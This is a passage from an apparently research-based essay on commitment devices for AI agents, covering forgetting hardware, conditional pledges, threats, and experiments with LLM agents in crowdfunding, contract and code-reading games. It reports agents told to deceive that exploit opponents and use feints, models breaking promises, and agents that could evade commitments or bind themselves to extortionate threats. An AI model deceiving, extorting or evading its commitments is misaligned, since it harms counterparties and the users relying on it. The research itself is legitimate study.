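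*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes letting the inspector see everything and then provably forget it. The proposal relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip can certify to outsiders which program is running inside. The inspected party can therefore check, before handing anything over, that the program will delete what it reads and release only an agreed answer.

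Their main example is the sale of information. A buyer wants to see it before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. With this hardware, the sale could work as follows:

1. The buyer puts the price in escrow.
2. The buyer's AI agent examines the information inside the sealed area.
3. If it approves, the seller gets the money and the buyer keeps the information.
4. If it doesn't, the hardware deletes the information and the buyer gets the money back.

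The countries could settle their dispute in a similar way, with inspectors who measured the army and then forgot its weak point. Two agents could also inspect each other's source code and each learn only whether the other would cooperate.

A party that can't credibly promise to ignore information can provably forget it instead. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers a purchase, it will raise its price the next day, so the customer hesitates to buy at first. The shop charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not, and earns 0.45 on average. A shop that provably forgets its customers charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

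The hardware is much faster than a cryptographic proof. Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% on one generation of Nvidia's AI chips. But researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by timing operations or observing which parts of memory a program uses. Defences exist against some of these attacks, but a buyer who gets past the hardware's protections keeps a copy that the seller believes is gone.

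A certificate of which program is running also doesn't show what the program will do. Such a certificate is enough for Tennenholtz's program, which only has to check for an exact copy, but not for a program that has to predict how an unfamiliar neural network will behave. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects advanced AI systems to be hard to read even for other AI systems, and points out that researchers still can't fully explain how the 302 neurons of a well-studied worm produce its behaviour. An agent might also prepare a way around its commitment before anyone inspects it, for instance by changing something in its surroundings. Leskelä suggests that agents could jointly build a much more powerful system to check their commitments, but doubts that the agreements it made possible would always justify building it.

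### Threats

Dafoe and colleagues note that the precision of conditional commitments makes them useful for threats as well as promises. The damage a threat can do depends mainly on what the device controls. In the linear game, Ann can use her contract to press Ben to give 20 tokens for her 7, but at worst the contract withholds her tokens and leaves him with the 20 he started with. The contract that controls the well can leave him 50 worse off than if he had never met her. A reaction function could make either threat, so limiting people to pledges about actions doesn't prevent extortion, but limiting the contract to its owner's deposit prevents the most damaging threats.

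Readable code can encourage a threat or discourage one. If Ann can see that Ben's program pays when someone threatens the well, she knows a threat will work. If she can see that it never pays, she has no reason to threaten him, provided she reads it before committing herself. Once she has a contract in place that she can't withdraw, Ben's refusal costs each of them 50.

Forgetting can also either protect people from extortion or help a bargainer hold out. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that kills shopkeepers who offer it too little, to frighten the next one into paying more. If all the shopkeepers provably forgot the past, violence would no longer build a reputation, and in the model the gang would accept small payments. In another example, a carpet buyer takes a drug that makes him forget how the haggling has gone, and repeats his offer of $4,000 for a rug priced at $10,000. The seller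 sees that waiting won't change the buyer's mind and gives in.

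## AI agents given pledges, mediators and contracts

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts for a user, for example by buying things or negotiating a price. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems for agents' dealings with one another, including commitment devices. It suggests that agents could use assurance contracts, for instance to limit risky AI development if others do the same.

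That use is closer to the National Popular Vote compact than to Kickstarter, because a company that pledges not to train a certain kind of model pledges no money for a website to collect. A smart contract could count the signatories but couldn't verify what they were training, so inspectors would have to visit their data centres and report back, like the engineer who signs for the footbridge. The threshold would still let a company sign early without having to slow down alone.

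There seems to be no experiment on an agreement of that kind. Researchers have instead given language models commitments to use in simple games. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) put models in a crowdfunding campaign. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let them appoint mediators and sign contracts, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models negotiate their own terms. Models wrote whole strategies as code in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The programs could read one another only in the second of these studies.

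| Study | Players in a game | Who plays whom | What enforces commitments | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 15 backers and a founder | Copies of one model | The simulation locks the money | GPT-5.6 (two versions), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Every combination of models | The game makes the mediator's moves and the contract's payments | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (two settings), GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B |
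| Wyse and colleagues | 2 | Copies of one model | Code, or a judge model that interprets the agreement | GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 (two versions), Qwen 3 (two versions) |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 | Copies of one model in some tests, a mixture in others | Nothing, since players make no commitments to one another | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | 2 | Copies of one model | The game runs the submitted programs | Kimi K2 |

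None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The models in Fu and colleagues' study come closest, since the study ran them in September 2026, but three of the seven are fast, cheap "flash" versions. It is hard to guess how stronger models would differ. They would presumably write better contracts and make fewer mistakes, but they might also free-ride more, like the reasoning models in the studies that Teo cites.

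### Fifteen backers and a threshold of fourteen

In the crowdfunding game, each of fifteen backers has 1 unit of money. The founder can launch the project once pledges reach 14, so any two holdouts can block it. In each of nine rounds, a backer can pledge, wait or withdraw an earlier pledge, knowing the total from the round before but not who has pledged. Each backer states a probability of acting, and the simulation draws the action. Backers who have pledged receive 1.15 units in the round after the launch. If the founder has not launched by the end of round 9, these backers get their money back.

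Nobody can enjoy this reward without paying for it, and the refund is certain. Even so, 8 of the 35 campaigns (23%) with no further mechanism failed. The refund returned the backers' money without the 3% a round it would have earned in the bank. A backer who pledges in round 1 to a campaign that never launches ends with 1.03 units, while one who leaves the money in the bank ends with 1.34. Kickstarter backers don't lose interest this way, because the site doesn't charge their cards until the campaign succeeds.

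Even a successful pledge can lose out to the bank if it has to wait too long:

| When the launch comes | Rounds of interest missed | Value of 1 unit left in the bank | Value of 1 unit pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same round as the pledge | 2 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| One round later | 3 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Two rounds later | 4 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Three rounds later | 5 | 1.16 | 1.15 |

The best moment to pledge is therefore just before the total reaches 14, but the total never gets there if all the backers wait. After the first round, the average campaign had 6.3 units.

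Claude Sonnet 5 failed in all five of its campaigns, Qwen3.8 Flash in two and one version of GPT-5.6 in one, while the other four models always launched. Every backer in a campaign was a copy of the same model, so a cautious backer faced fourteen others that were just as cautious. In a mixed group, one or two copies of Sonnet among thirteen or fourteen bolder backers might have joined in once the total was high, or they might have blocked the launch.

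Fu and colleagues also tried easier terms, with a goal of 12, a reward of 1.25 and interest of 2%. On those terms, a pledge earns more than the bank if the project launches, no matter how long the launch takes. Sonnet still failed in all five campaigns without a mechanism. On harder terms, with a goal of 15, a reward of 1.10 and interest of 4%, a pledge pays off only if the project launches in the same round, and a single holdout can prevent that. Yet GLM-5.3 Flash and the other version of GPT-5.6 launched the project every time. The models seem to differ more in their predictions about one another than in how they respond to the terms.

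The researchers then added one of three ways to commit:

- With paid pledges, the founder offers chosen backers a bonus for a pledge that they cannot withdraw. The founder owes the bonus only if the project launches, so it is the reverse of a refund bonus and gives no comfort to someone who expects failure.
- With letters of intent, the founder asks backers to commit without payment, and a signer can leave after one round's notice. The founder can publish the total committed.
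- With a backer coalition, the backers organise themselves. Joining locks in a pledge until the launch unless the member goes through an exit procedure. Members can see who else has joined, and can vote to tell outsiders the total.

| | No mechanism | Paid pledges | Letters of intent | Backer coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns launched | 27 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| The same, without Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
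| Average round of launch | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Welfare, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Paid pledges produced the most launches, while coalitions produced the quickest launches and the highest welfare, which is the total of what all the players end with. The difference in the number of launches came from Sonnet, which launched in all five campaigns with paid pledges and in none with letters or coalitions.

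Those five launches didn't make the players better off. Their welfare averaged 0.59, compared with 0.63 when Sonnet had no mechanism and never launched. This could happen only if pledged money sat in the pool for several rounds, so the launches must have come late. The comparison of launch rounds leaves out failed campaigns, so Sonnet's late launches raise the average for paid pledges, while its failures don't affect the other three averages. This weakens the evidence for Fu and colleagues' conclusion that paying for commitments hardly speeds up a launch.

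Their main finding, that early commitment matters most, draws on crowdfunding and two other games. In one, depositors can withdraw their savings from a bank, and in the other, lenders can refuse to renew a loan. Without a mechanism, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed, because each person who took money out left less for everyone else. Depositor coalitions raised the banks' survival rate from 23% to 74%. The borrowers' highest survival rate was 63%, with unpaid agreements that they had asked the lenders to sign.

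Groups succeeded 82% of the time when more than 45% of participants had committed within three rounds, and 37% of the time when no more than 10% had. In crowdfunding, early commitment was associated with earlier launches. Similarly, in the human experiments with refund bonuses, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered.

But these are correlations, and the low-commitment group includes all the games in which nobody could commit. Without those games, the banks' survival rate still rises from 58% at the lowest level of early commitment to 91% at the highest. Even that rise might reflect the models' dispositions, since a model willing to commit early is probably also willing to leave its money in place. It might also reflect the timing of information. Players learn ordinary totals a round late but can learn about offers and commitments before they decide, so a coalition member is better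 informed as well as bound. Fu and colleagues leave separating these two effects to later work.

### Mediators and contracts

The backers in the crowdfunding game could use only commitments that the researchers had designed, but Tewolde and colleagues had the models design their own in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each of three players has 1 point and either keeps or contributes it. Each contributed point returns 0.5 points to every player. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if everyone keeps their point, but whatever the others do, a player gets 0.5 more by keeping their point than by contributing it.

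A mediator in this experiment is a program that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. A good plan for the public goods game is to contribute for all three players if they all delegate, and otherwise to keep the points of any who delegated. Delegating then amounts to a pledge to contribute if both other players delegate too.

A contract lets the players make their own moves but transfers points between them afterwards. Suppose it requires anyone who keeps their point to transfer 0.3 to each of the other two players. A player who keeps their point then gains 0.5 but loses 0.6, so contributing is better whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, no transfers take place.

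Each model proposed a mediator or a contract and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The players then decided whether to use the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators and contracts with repeated play among the same partners, and with play among changing partners who could see one another's records. "Share of the possible gain" in the table runs from 0%, when everyone defects, to 100%, when everyone cooperates.

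| | All four games: share of the possible gain | Public goods game: average points | Public goods game: share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 1.02 | 3% |
| Changing partners, with records of partners and their past partners | 23% | 1.05 | 10% |
| Changing partners, with records of partners only | 32% | 1.09 | 17% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 1.17 | 33% |
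| Mediator | 70% | 1.24 | 47% |
| Contract | 80% | 1.44 | 88% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o (from 2024) defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Even GPT-4o kept its point about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

Mediators and contracts were about equally successful in the prisoner's dilemma, but contracts did far better in the three-player game. If a mediator requires everyone to delegate, a single agent can stop it by not delegating. When three agents each delegate independently 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and the mediators that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 proposed for the three-player game were often badly designed. By contrast, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping, whatever the other players did, so a player who had accepted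 such a contract didn't need to guess their choices.

This depends on someone having the power to collect the payments, which the game did automatically. Contracts also let points change hands in ways that a mediator doesn't allow. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it could have had by refusing every contract and keeping its money. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply contributed. Both averages are very uncertain, because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times. They say that Claude could be "overly nice" with contracts.

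The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. With no mechanism, competition drove out the models that still contributed now and then, and the average in the public goods game fell to 1, its lowest possible level. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, competition drove out the models that used the mechanism badly, and the average rose to almost exactly 1.5. In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but they also leave universal defection as an equilibrium, so theory alone would not have predicted the large differences in the table.

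These contracts always had an exact meaning in the game, but Wyse and colleagues tested agreements that leave more to interpretation. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. Each earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. Players can promise to use their own chips for some of their partner's later moves in return for the same help, but nothing forces them to keep the promise.

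On average, the players failed to keep 32% of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. These figures include cases in which a player had run out of chips.

In some games, the players could negotiate a contract before their first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares that each player would pay for, and the game transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the two versions had opposite effects:

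| | No contract | Contract in code | Contract in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which both players reached the goal | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Further promises proposed per game | – | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Contracts in ordinary language and contracts in code both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals. Players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer of these deals. When they turned one down, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with a contract in code. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate, so the problem was mainly how the players relied on their contract, not how the judge read it. An incomplete agreement can therefore leave people worse off than no agreement if it makes them think they have finished negotiating.

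On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Contracts in code raised the dependent player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the independent player's. An independent player that served its user well would have asked for something in return. These are older models, and most played each board only once with each kind of contract.

### Strategies written as code

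An agent that acts thousands of times a day can't ask its user to approve every move, but the user could approve a strategy in advance. Willis and colleagues had three models describe strategies in words and then turn each one into a program, producing 9,216 programs in total. Half of the prompts asked for a collective strategy and half for a selfish one, with synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic" so that no single word would decide the result.

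The programs played for 20 rounds, and each could see only how many of the others had contributed in the previous round. Such a program resembles a contribution schedule, like the one Teo elicited from Qwen 2.5 one answer at a time. But it responds to what the others did in the previous round, and the other players can't rely on it because they can't read it.

In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and everyone gets an equal share. In the threshold game, a contributor gives up 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes. Contributors get no refund if the group falls short.

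Willis and colleagues first mixed the collective and selfish programs of a single model, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, cooperation among the Claude and GPT programs collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to about 40%. Cooperation among Gemini's programs held up even when all of them were selfish, because many of the selfish programs contributed in the first round. But Gemini's collective programs were the least generous. In a group of four, they behaved most like a rule to contribute only if all three others had, whereas Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule to contribute if at least one other had.

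Groups in the threshold game did best when about half of their programs were collective. When more were collective, too many contributed, and the contributions beyond the threshold were wasted. When fewer were, the group fell short, and the results worsened faster in larger groups. The programs had no way to settle which of them should contribute. A mechanism that collects only as many contributions as the project needs would solve that problem.

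The researchers then simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. Groups now contained programs from all three models. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 rounds of copying:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game: users who chose a collective strategy | 40% | 11% |
| Public goods game: welfare | 65% | 4% |
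| Threshold game: users who chose a collective strategy | 18% | 9% |
| Threshold game: welfare | 57% | 23% |

Welfare again runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. In the threshold game with 64 players, the worst total comes when 31 contribute, one short of the threshold. A group in which nobody contributes scores 24%, so the large groups, at 23%, did no better than if everyone had always kept their points.

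Small groups protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, consist entirely of collective programs. These groups earn a lot, so other users copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective programs. But players in the larger public goods game also have much less reason to contribute, because a contributed point returns only 0.03 points to its owner, compared with 0.5 in a group of four. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The researchers did not run the copying simulation with groups of 256. The simulation also assumes that users care only about what their agents earn, and Willis and colleagues present the result as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. They suggest that large populations of agents will need institutions that support cooperation, such as reputations or ways to communicate.

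Another option is to let programs read one another, as program equilibrium requires. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand strategic code well enough to do this. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were hidden. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was mostly following the code's logic.

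If an agent in a group reads each program with 88% accuracy and its errors are independent, it would read three other programs all correctly 68% of the time, and fourteen all correctly only 17% of the time. The test question was also easier than the one that matters in program equilibrium, which is how another program will respond to one's own. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the chance of a mistake would still grow with the number of programs to read.

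Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, write programs to play against each other over ten matches. Each program received the other's source code before it moved. After every match, each model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coloured coins and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour.

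The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents focused on countering exploitation and often imitated the opponent directly. These results are encouraging, although an opponent that shares an agent's training may be unusually easy to anticipate. The experiment also had only two players, so it did not test the problem that Ann, Ben and Carla had, in which one person's refusal has to release several others at once.

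### Commitments used as threats

Like Dafoe and colleagues, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that giving agents the power to commit themselves would also help them extort others.

These experiments provide little evidence about that danger, because most of them allowed only helpful commitments. In the crowdfunding game, backers could bind themselves to pledge but not to refuse. If they could do both, any two of the fifteen could bind themselves to refuse unless the founder paid them. The threat would do the most harm if the other thirteen had pledged in the first round and waited in vain until the end. The players would then have about 16.1 units in total, compared with 22.8 if everyone had pledged and the founder had launched in the first round. Every backer would still have slightly more than the 1 unit they started with.

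In Fu and colleagues' simulation, the bank fails once depositors have withdrawn more than 8.48 of their 15 units. About nine depositors could therefore demand payment from the bank by binding themselves to withdraw together if it refused. They would lose their own interest by carrying out the threat, but the bank's failure could reduce the total from 18.2 units to 13.9, less than the 15 deposited. The coalitions that saved most of the banks could bind their members only to stay, but a coalition free to write its own rules could have made this threat.

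In one version of the board game, the models negotiated how many points each would give the other for reaching the goal. When the player who could finish alone made take-it-or-leave-it offers, that player came out 7.4 points ahead on average. On 39% of the boards where one player depended on the other, only one of them received any points under the contract. This is hard bargaining rather than extortion, since a player who walks away leaves the other no worse off than if they had never met. Wyse and colleagues had not told the models to deceive or threaten, only to maximise their own scores.

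A conditional pledge contains both a promise and a threat. An agent that pledges to contribute only if the others do is also announcing that it will withhold its money if they don't, and the others' cooperation depends on their believing it. This complicates any attempt to build commitment devices for agents that allow promises and forbid threats, as the crowdfunding game in effect did.
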